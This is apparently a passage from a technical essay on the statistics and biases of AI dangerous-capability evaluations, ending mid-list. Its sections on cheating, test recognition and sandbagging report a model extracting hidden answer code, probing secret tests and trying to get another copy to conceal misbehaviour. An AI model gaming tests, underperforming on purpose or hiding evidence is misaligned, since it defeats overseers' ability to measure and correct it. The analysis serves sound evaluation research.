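|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |

With 59 runs, almost half of the models at 1% would trigger a false alarm. Doubling the number of runs cuts this to 13% without increasing the share of dangerous models that pass. A developer that wants fewer false alarms can therefore do more runs instead of asking for a looser limit.

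The developer has to choose one row before it starts testing. Suppose it instead does 59 runs, extends the test to 93 if it sees a completion, and then to 124 if the model still hasn't passed. A model with a true rate of 5% would get three chances to pass and would pass about 9% of the time.

The developer also needs a rule for unclear results. A model's rate is shown to be above 5% only if the lower bound exceeds 5%, which takes at least three completions in ten runs. GPT-5.5 would meet this condition with the higher published count but not with the lower one. A result of 2 in 10 neither rules out a rate above 5% nor establishes one. A precautionary policy would treat the model as over the limit until more runs showed whether it was.

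More runs are affordable, at least for limits of around 1% to 5%. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, 59 runs would cost about $5,000 and 299 about $25,000. Runs on the harder network cost more. A successful run by GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so 59 such runs would cost about $25,000. These figures leave out staff and the computers that simulate the network, but they are small compared with the damage from a wrong release decision. Testing to a limit of 0.01% would cost about $2.5 million for each version of a model at $85 a run.

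A developer still needs to justify the limit itself. Suppose an estimate of harm led a developer to set a limit of 3.3% on the success rate of real attacks on large companies. If a model succeeded as often in real attacks as on the simulated network, showing that it is below this limit would take about 90 runs without a completion. That assumption is doubtful, since the simulated network has no defenders.

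### Deciding when to stop

Testers can save money by ending a test early if their method accounts for early stopping. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduced a free tool that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or have stopped changing. It measures precision with a credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability, given the data and the model's starting assumptions. In AISI's trials on public benchmarks, the tool cut the planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the score estimates. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool, gives 200 questions with ten attempts at each as a typical case.

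Stopping a test because the estimate is precise is safer than stopping because it is favourable, but how precise it must be depends on the decision. An interval from 0% to 4% is narrow enough to compare two chatbots, but it can't show that a dangerous behaviour occurs less than 1% of the time. AISI warns that stopping is riskiest when a model rarely succeeds, because a single success may be what the test was meant to find. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

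### Tasks that resemble each other

All these bounds assume that runs are independent, but benchmarks often violate this assumption by including groups of related tasks. For example, ten tasks might use variations of the same software flaw, and a model that can exploit the flaw will tend to solve all ten.

Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size. If a test has n tasks in families of m, and ρ is the correlation between the results on two tasks in the same family, then

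effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The denominator accounts for the variation each task shares with the m − 1 others in its family. If ρ is 0, the tasks are independent and all n count, while if ρ is 1, each family counts as a single task. For 100 tasks in ten families of ten, with ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 100 ÷ 5.5, or about 18.

This can reverse a decision. The hypothetical model that solved 12 of 100 simulated break-ins had an upper bound of about 19%, just below its pass mark of 20%. If the 100 tasks count as only 18, the result is equivalent to about 2 successes in 18, and the upper bound rises to about 31%.

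In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic recommended correcting the standard error for related questions, and found that on popular benchmarks the corrected error could be more than three times as large as the uncorrected one. He also advised testers comparing two models to give both the same questions and analyse the differences question by question, which removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others.

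Repeating a task creates a similar problem, because more runs do not add more tasks. AISI has six cyber tasks that it estimates would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every run. If these were a random sample of such tasks, six successes would show with 95% confidence only that the model can solve at least 61% of such tasks. When AISI calculates error bars for its estimates of how long a task models can complete, it resamples both the tasks and the runs. AISI has also published HiBayES, a statistical framework for data with this structure of repeated runs within each task.

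The simulated network is an extreme case, since all ten runs use the same network. The exact intervals are valid for claims about The Last Ones, but for a claim about company networks in general, the ten runs are a single family. With ρ = 0.5, they would count as 1.8 independent runs, and a million runs on the same network would count as just under 2. Nobody can estimate ρ well from a handful of networks, but GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones and failed every attempt on Zero Energy, so results can vary far more between networks than between runs. A developer with money for 50 more runs would learn more about real attacks by doing ten on each of five new networks, though building the networks would cost extra.

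### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

Some dangerous behaviour matters even if it occurs far less than 1% of the time. Suppose a developer tests a model with 30,000 random user requests and never sees it give usable instructions for a weapon. The upper bound on the rate of such responses is 0.01%. If users send a million such requests a day, the model could still give these instructions up to 100 times a day, consistent with the test result.

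Testers can learn more from the same number of requests if they look at probabilities instead of just counting failures. For each request, they estimate how likely the model is to give the harmful answer, even if it never does. Most of these probabilities will be tiny. The testers then look at how the largest one grows as they include more requests, and extrapolate to the number of requests they expect in use. Hydrologists use much the same method to estimate the size of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

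*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) uses this approach to forecast risks at up to 1,000 times the number of requests tested. The approach assumes that the pattern continues beyond the data and that real requests resemble the test requests. The second assumption fails when an attacker searches for a request that works, because the worst request they find may not resemble any in a random sample.

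### The same limit in safety-critical software

Software engineers reached the limits of testing decades before AI developers did. To show with 99% confidence that a reactor shutdown program fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, testers need about 4,600 demands without a failure, which is the n that makes (1 − 0.001)ⁿ equal to 0.01. Running that many tests is a lot of work but possible with simulated demands.

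Aviation sets a much harder target, usually one per billion flight hours for failures that could destroy an aircraft. Showing that rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours, or 342,000 years, without a failure. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, it would take more than 300 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) and Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that nobody could establish such rates for software by testing. Butler and Finelli added that running several independently written programs side by side would not solve the problem, because the programs might fail on the same inputs.

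Littlewood and Strigini also showed that if testers know nothing about the failure rate beforehand, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Similarly, if ten attacks fail, and every success rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely before the test, the chance that the next ten also fail is 11 ÷ 21, or about 52%. To justify a higher figure, testers would need evidence from outside these ten runs that the model is incapable.

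Aviation regulators kept the numerical target for aircraft functions but did not require anyone to prove by testing that software meets it. The industry's software standard, DO-178, instead requires more rigorous development and checking for software whose failure would have worse consequences. Nuclear regulators took a similar approach. The NRC does not accept a numerical reliability goal as the only basis for approving digital safety systems. UK inspectors look for good development practice and independent checks of the finished software. Plants can also add a second protection system of a different design.

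Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check that the software met its safety requirements. This checking consists mainly of code reviews, automated code analysis and testing. Software-related accidents came from wrong or missing requirements, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor.

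AI developers can't simply copy this approach. Engineers can review flight software because they understand how it works, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that such understanding is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. They suggest that engineers who can't assure a component well add one they can, such as a simple guard that checks the first component's actions while it runs. A developer that adds a guard no longer has to prove from test runs alone that the model will almost never do harm, but it must then make a control argument and show that the guard works.

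## Systematic error in AI evaluations

Repeating an evaluation doesn't remove a bias, so developers have to look for each bias, work out which way it pushes the score, and allow for it separately from the random variation between runs.

Systematic error can cause a false pass if it makes the score too low, or a false alarm if it makes the score too high.

| Source of bias | Usual effect on the measured ability |
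|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Too low |
| Small computing budget | Too low |
| Grader rejects correct answers | Too low |
| Grader accepts incomplete answers | Too high |
| Model trained on the test items | Too high |
| Testers count cheating as success | Too high |
| Testers count cheating as failure | Too low, if the model could have done the task honestly |
| Model recognises the test and holds back | Too low |

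### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Testers write better prompts, give the model tools, and build a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, keep notes and check its own work. They may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. If they do any of this badly, the score is too low.

Elicitation can have a very large effect on a model's score. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a model that, in an earlier test, had shown little skill at exploiting software flaws. Google's Project Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, cites METR's 2024 finding that on some tasks elicitation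 made much more difference than the model version. When a developer clears a new model because it scores about the same as the old one, the scores could therefore reflect how much effort the testers put into each model rather than what each model can do.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the target of elicitation as the score a motivated attacker could reach with a comparable amount of work. It leaves open how much effort testers should make, because there is always some way to improve a model further. Under the *Safety case template for frontier AI*, the effort required depends on the attacker. A case about unskilled criminals may need only modest elicitation. For skilled attackers, testers should keep revising the prompts, scaffold and training until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and more work brings little improvement. Even then, a government's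 hackers may have private collections of software flaws to train the model on, which testers can't copy.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* concludes that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on a model's capabilities. That is right if the bound has to hold against every technique anyone might ever invent. A safety case usually needs only a weaker claim, such as that attackers with a given budget won't get the model past the threshold within a year. Testers can gather evidence for such a claim, though they need a wide margin. They can't limit the claim to a year if the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can withdraw the weights when a better scaffold appears.

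### Computing budget

The budget is the easiest part of elicitation to study, since testers can run the same model with different limits and compare the scores. AISI's *More compute, more capability* did this for cyber tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the task length at the same success rate rose to about 14 hours.

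A token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would take, and a task that takes a person an hour needs millions. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. If the testers had stopped every run at 10 million, they would have counted no complete attacks, and a thousand more runs would have made that result look more certain without correcting the error.

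In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which extra tokens stop helping. On AISI's 71 shorter cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, probably because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was stuck and Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. If a model is still improving at the cap, its score is only a lower bound on what it could do with more tokens.

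Results in other subjects are mixed. The next table shows the average improvement when McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget above the usual published level.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
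| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The usual token budgets for software were already large, so the small gains there don't show that tokens are unimportant. AISI reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Results also differ greatly between models, which the averages don't show, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. A developer can't use the gain on one benchmark as the allowance for another.

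Evaluators can't safely reuse last year's token budget, because newer models generally gain more from extra tokens. A budget that was nearly enough for an old model may be too small to show much of what its successor can do. AISI found that the trend in cyber ability over the past year was about 60% steeper when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

Testers can also overstate a model's abilities by giving it feedback it wouldn't get in real use. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run and counted the run as a success if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, this multiplied the score by 1.39 when the models got no feedback, and by 2.03 when they were told whether each answer was correct. Someone breaking into a computer gets similar feedback, because they can see whether the attack worked. But a novice following instructions for growing a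 pathogen might not find out about a mistake for weeks, if at all, so a biology test that gave the model this feedback could overstate the danger.

### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from open-source software. A model writes a fix without seeing the tests that grade it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In one, the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

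The 59.4% rate applies only to the 138 hard problems the company chose to audit, and the rate for the whole benchmark could be much lower. But the 82 faulty problems found in the audit are about 16% of the full 500. A model that fixed every bug correctly but could not guess the hidden requirements would therefore score at most about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, so most of the models' apparent shortfall could be due to faulty problems.

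However, some models had been exposed to the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them contained information about a later change to the software. When testers probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Readers can't tell from the published score whether the faulty tests lowered it more than the leaked answers raised it.

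OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The best model had passed 80.3% of the public tasks, so if only 70% are sound, at least 10 percentage points of its score came from broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers flagged 9.4% of the benchmark for this problem, and the automated review flagged 4.1%.

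Keeping a test private protects it against leaks but also prevents outsiders from finding its faults. Comparing results on public and private tasks may reveal a leak, but it can also mislead. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR (2026) calculated this horizon with and without its public tasks. The difference was small for most models, but Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7 when the public tasks were excluded. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks. Almost all of the drop came from the five tasks that involved optimising AI software, and Opus 4.6 also does well on such work elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop shows only how much a few tasks can affect the result.

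### Cheating

A model may also get a high score by breaking the rules. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests checked.

The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how testers score these attempts:

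- If they count as failures, which is METR's normal rule, the horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40.
- If METR discards them, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.
- If they count as successes, it is over 270 hours.

None of these is clearly the right figure. Treating attempts that used a shortcut as failures may underestimate the model, which might otherwise have solved some of the tasks honestly. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes would not show that the model can carry out weeks of research, although breaking into the test environment is a sign of hacking ability.

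If a company had set a limit of 40 hours, the model would pass under the first rule and fail under the other two, so the company would need to choose the rule before seeing the results. Testers would also have to assume they had caught most of the cheating, since any they missed would count as success under all three rules.

METR considered none of the three figures robust, so the time-horizon test in effect no longer helped to answer the question it was built for. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research, basing this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

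### Mistakes in the analysis

Even with perfect tasks, testers can introduce a bias when they turn the results into a single figure. To calculate a time horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on about 230 tasks of different lengths and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made all these curves slightly too flat. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the strongest models' horizons had been too long. The correction reduced recent horizons by up to 20%.

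The same mistake had made the 80% horizons too short. Because of it, a policy based on the 50% figure would have been too strict, and one based on the 80% figure would have been too lenient.

A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, which can lengthen the 50% horizon. When METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. Other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Correcting for uncertainty in the task lengths might lower them by another 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

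Most of these changes keep the estimates within METR's published confidence intervals, which are very wide. But they mostly shift the estimates in the same direction, so the true value is more likely to be on that side of the interval.

### When the model recognises the test

Tests of a model's behavior can also mislead because the model may behave better when it thinks someone is watching. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company, with chances to sabotage safety research, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. An automated grader flagged a few cases of sabotage. Human reviewers checked a sample of the flagged cases and judged every case in the sample to be a false alarm.

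The researchers also recorded how often each model mentioned, without prompting, that it might be in a test.

| Model | Without step-by-step reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release version | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 never mentioned it, but its zero isn't comparable with the other figures because the testers could not read GPT-5's reasoning and the model wrote less while using tools. Claude Opus 4.1 generally had lower rates than the two models in the table.

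These rates don't measure how much recognising a test changed the results. Models often raised the possibility of a test and then carried on as if the job were real. They might also have recognised a test without mentioning it. When Souly and colleagues asked them directly, the Claude models could usually tell the sabotage scenarios from records of real work.

The simulation itself was fairly convincing. On ordinary coding jobs, the best model could tell it from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage tasks were recognizable as tests because they were sensitive. Souly and colleagues point out that a model given the same sensitive task in real use would be suspicious there too, in which case the test would still be a fair guide to its behavior. This argument is reasonable for work that an AI company might really give its model, but harder to accept for an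 extreme situation that the model will probably never meet outside a test.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model could deliberately do badly on an evaluation, for example to avoid restrictions. Researchers call this sandbagging. In 2024, *Safety case template for frontier AI* described it as hypothetical and said models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* points out that a developer could also train a model to fail dangerous-capability tests to make it seem less capable.

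The main check for deliberate underperformance is to fine-tune the model on good solutions to tasks very similar to those in the test. If the model was underperforming deliberately, the training should raise its score towards its real ability. Developers can also compare successive models for suspicious drops below the trend, and read a model's reasoning for signs that it plans to fail.

Each check for sandbagging depends on assumptions. Fine-tuning works only if the example solutions are good and the model can't resist the training. Good examples are hard to produce for a task with hundreds of steps. The trend across models can fail to reveal sandbagging if each model holds back by a similar amount, because the trend still looks smooth. A model's reasoning is useful evidence only if testers can see it and it reflects what the model is doing.

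These checks still give some reason for reassurance. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour fairly overt, and took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse. OpenAI monitors the model closely in internal use and avoids training against its written reasoning, so the model has less reason to hide its intentions there. But the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR therefore says it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. It doesn't think pre-release tests can settle this without deep access to a company's internal systems.

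A clean result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise the check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model would hold back, and that a check catches 80% of such models and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 2%. If the model recognises the check three times out of four, and behaves well whenever it does, the check catches only 20% of such models, and a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%.

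### An error budget for one score

Engineers list the errors in a measurement, with the size of each, in an error budget. Suppose a model solves 24 of 200 simulated break-ins, for a score of 12%, and the limit is 20%. The usual formula for the one-sided 95% upper bound gives:

0.12 + 1.645 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.158

So if random error were the only problem, the model would clear the limit with a bound of 15.8%. (The exact method gives about 16.5%, which doesn't change the decision.)

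If skilled users could multiply the success rate by 1.6, the bound would rise to 1.6 × 15.8%, or about 25%, and the model would exceed the limit. A factor of 1.6 is large but plausible. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, letting models submit more than one answer was enough to multiply scores by 1.11 to 1.71, depending on the benchmark. For this model to pass, the developer would have to show that the factor is at most about 1.27.

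More testing helps very little because it can remove the scatter but would still leave an estimate of 19.2% (12% × 1.6), only 0.8 percentage points under 20%. The developer would need about 11,400 different tasks, with the score staying at 12%, to bring the bound below 20%. If the factor were 1.7, the estimate would be 20.4% before any allowance for scatter, and no number of tasks would bring the bound below 20%.

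The developer might be tempted to combine the two errors with the square root that nuclear engineers use for independent random errors. The scatter takes up 3.8 points and the elicitation gap 7.2 points, so the combined allowance would be:

√(3.8² + 7.2²) ≈ 8.1 points

This puts the bound at 20.1%, which wrongly suggests that the model narrowly misses the threshold and would meet it with a few more tasks. The elicitation gap is a bias that doesn't cancel, because skilled users consistently get more out of the model than the testers did. The mistake grows with several such biases, because they add up. Three that each lower the score by 3 points lower it by 9 in total, while taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives only 5.2.

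Even plain addition gives only 23%, because better elicitation would multiply the uncertain success rate as well as the measured one.

A fuller budget would include the other biases. Suppose reviewers find that the graders for 20 tasks reject correct answers, that none of these tasks are among the model's 24 successes, and that the model cheated to get four of those successes.

| Step | Successes | Score | Upper 95% bound |
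|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 24 of 200 | 12.0% | 15.8% |
| Remove the 20 faulty tasks | 24 of 180 | 13.3% | 17.5% |
| Count the four cheats as failures | 20 of 180 | 11.1% | 15.0% |
| Multiply by 1.6 for elicitation | | 17.8% | 23.9% |

The two corrections almost offset each other, but only because reviewers found actual cases of both kinds of error. A developer who only suspects that leaked answers raised the score shouldn't subtract anything, since a wrong guess could result in a dangerous model being cleared. If the model could have solved the four tasks it cheated on honestly, they count as successes and the final bound is 28%.

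### Where the elicitation allowance could come from

The factor of 1.6 is the least well-supported number in the budget, and developers rarely have a measured value to replace it. They could estimate one by fine-tuning the model on some of the tasks and comparing its scores on the rest before and after. They could also have a separate team build the best scaffold it can and rerun the test with a much larger token budget. It is best to test these improvements together because their effects may overlap. If a new scaffold and fine-tuning each multiply the score by 1.3, the combined factor might be close to 1.69, or barely above 1.3 if both fix the same failures.

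These methods measure what testers can do today. To estimate what users will be able to do later, a developer can retest its older models with the newest tools. Dividing the new score by the original one gives the factor by which the first test underestimated later performance. Nuclear plant operators measure instrument drift in a similar way, by checking each instrument months after calibrating it.

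Suppose five older models, each retested a year after release, give factors of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.6. If the next model is like the others, there is a one-in-six chance (about 17%) that its factor will be higher than all of them, making an allowance of 1.6 too small. It would take 19 retested models to bring this chance down to 5%. Because newer models tend to gain more from extra computing power, the factors from old models are probably too low for the next one.

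## Whether a general benchmark bounds a particular deployment

Even after correcting every error in a score, a developer knows only how well the model does on the benchmark. A safety case has to cover what particular people could do with the model in a particular setting, so a low score supports the case only if it puts an upper limit on those people's chance of causing harm.

### When a low score is an upper bound

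Suppose a model manages to exploit a software flaw in 5% of test attempts. The developer wants to conclude that criminals using the model will break into a company's network at most 5% of the time. Let B stand for a working exploit and H for a successful break-in. Then

P(H) = P(B) × P(H given B) + P(not B) × P(H given not B)

If nobody can break in without an exploit, the last term is zero. P(H given B) can't be more than 1, so P(H) is at most P(B). But P(B) is the chance of finding an exploit in real use, which could be higher than 5% if criminals have better tools or easier targets than the testers did. For the bound to hold, the harmful act must require success at the benchmark task, and the test must give the model every advantage it would have in use.

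The first condition fails when there are other routes to the harm. Suppose the model scored only 5% on software flaws, but attackers can also get into the network by phishing, which works 20% of the time. Their chance of getting in by either route is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.95, or 24%.

The second condition fails when a human helps the model. Suppose a task has five steps, and the model has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 2% chance of completing the last. On its own, it finishes the task about 1.3% of the time. If a user does the last step, the figure rises to about 66%. Better tools can have the same effect.

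An attacker may also try more often than the testers did. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. To keep the chance over 300 attempts below 5%, the rate per attempt would have to be below 0.017%, and showing that with 95% confidence would take about 17,500 test runs without a success.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a model lacks some necessary skill, all 300 attempts may fail for the same reason. The realistic number of attempts also varies. Software can attack 300 computers in a night, while someone growing cells in a laboratory may need weeks for each attempt.

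A developer can close some of these gaps by testing each route, letting skilled people help the model, and counting the model as successful if it succeeds at least once in 300 attempts. It is harder to be sure that the list of routes is complete.

### Testing the validity of one claim

A developer who can't prove a bound may still argue that a score is good evidence. For example, the developer might cite a model's score on a set of virology questions to support the claim that novices with the model are no more likely to produce a virus in a laboratory than novices with only the internet.

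*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) adapts questions from psychological testing that a developer could ask about this evidence.

| Kind of validity | Question about the evidence | How it could fail here |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover everything relevant to the claim? | The questions cover troubleshooting but not how to keep cells free of contamination |
| Construct | Does the score measure the property the claim is about? | The model knows the answers but can't explain them to a beginner |
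| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Experts wrote clear questions, but novices ask vague ones |
| Criterion | Does the score agree with or predict an accepted measure? | Models with higher scores don't help people more in laboratory trials |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Developers train models to do well on these questions |

On this view, validity depends on the claim as well as the test. The same score could be good evidence that the model would do well on similar virology questions, which anyone can check. The claim about novices is much further from the evidence because it relies on an abstract property, something like "usefulness to a beginner in a laboratory", that nobody can observe directly. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a wider gap between evidence and claim requires stronger support. They also warn against discarding a test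 because it can't support the broadest claim, since it may still support a narrower one.

The distinction also has legal consequences. The EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, and companies with such models have more obligations. Benchmarks that don't measure risk make that classification less reliable.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

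Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested a claim very close to this one. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

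The tasks resembled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a type of virus common in gene therapy. The core sequence of tasks was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The AI group did slightly worse, but with only nine successes in total, AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The trial was large enough to detect a very big effect. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend a sample size that gives at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest increase that would be a safety concern, and use a fivefold increase as their example. With 6.6% of the control group succeeding, the usual approximate formula gives about 53 people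 per group to detect a fivefold increase and about 525 to detect a doubling.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks in the trial, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end is the same as before by coincidence.) Their model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

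The factor for a whole attack can differ from the factor for one task. If AI multiplied the chance of success at each of three consecutive steps by 1.42, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. In the pooled analysis, the estimated factor for the core sequence was only 1.32, but its interval, from 0.69 to 2.35, is too wide to show whether the effects compound.

Other results also suggested that AI helped. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and those who succeeded did so about six days sooner. Some people who ran out of time might have finished in a longer trial, and a determined attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks.

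### From question scores to laboratory work

Models did far better on written tests at about the same time. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists on practical virology problems. In the paper's own study, novices who used AI to work on biology problems at a computer were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Anyone who had used that factor to predict success in the laboratory would have greatly overestimated it.

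The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, partly because the starting rates differ. When 55% of people can grow cells without AI, even perfect help can't multiply the success rate by more than about 1.8. But the starting rate doesn't explain the result for the core sequence, where fewer than one in 14 people in the control group succeeded, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

The laboratory participants' conversations with the models suggest some reasons for the difference. Participants could usually get step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but assembling DNA required exact sequences and materials, which the models often got wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching.

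In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often scored higher than novices using them. A model's own score can therefore overstate what a novice will achieve with it. It can also understate what someone able to correct the model's mistakes will achieve. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone and people with the model to tell these cases apart.

The laboratory trial is good evidence that a high score on biology questions doesn't guarantee a large increase in laboratory success. An inability argument depends on inferring a small increase from a low score. The trial couldn't test that inference because all its models scored well on such questions.

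It also can't show how much newer models would help. Several generations have come out since mid-2025, and a better model could remove some of the obstacles even if the user's manual skill stayed the same. For example, if a new model gives correct DNA sequences and materials, the result for that task could change quickly. Users may also have become better at asking for help.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting the increase for a new model from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials. This would be much faster than running a new trial for every release. But each trial gives only one or a few data points, so a formula that uses many benchmarks would need many trials. The prediction would be least reliable for a model that scores higher than any model in the earlier trials.

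### Problems with running uplift trials

Even a new trial for every model would leave problems of interpretation. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. The trials the interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. The next table gives examples of some of these problems from the two biology studies.

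| Problem | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The AI changes during the trial | Nobody can say which model the result applies to | Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the computer-based study, and 11% of participants used it |
| The control group uses AI | The difference between the groups shrinks | Four people in the laboratory trial's internet group admitted occasional use |
| People vary in their skill with AI | The result may not apply to more experienced users | The laboratory trial gave everyone four hours of AI training |
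| Participants know which group they are in | Their expectations may affect how hard they try | There is no placebo for an AI model |
| Participants differ from attackers | Attackers may have more time, money or motivation | Most people in the laboratory trial were undergraduates |
| The trial covers only part of the harm | AI may help more with the missing parts | The laboratory trial supplied the equipment and materials |

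Some of these problems had little effect here. Hong and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they left out the four people who had used AI, and Zhang and colleagues found that adding Opus 4 made no significant difference.

Paskov and colleagues think that most of the problems are familiar from trials in other fields, though often worse with AI. They say that only the first, an intervention that changes during the trial, is specific to systems based on language models. Researchers can avoid it by using a fixed version of the model, but then the results may be out of date by the time they are published. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and the paper came out six months later.

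Interviewees expected three of the 16 trials they discussed to remain unpublished because of security or commercial concerns. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the study may have missed problems that companies encounter in their own trials.

### A safety case for one set of safeguards

A developer can also collect evidence about its own deployment, much as a nuclear operator has to show that a general safety analysis holds at its own site. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) gives a hypothetical example. Without safeguards, the model could help a novice cause large-scale harm, so the developer can't argue that the model lacks the capability. It argues instead that safeguards such as filters and account bans keep the expected harm below a threshold.

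The argument turns the red team's effort into an estimate of risk:

1. Experts write a set of requests that represents the help an attacker would need.
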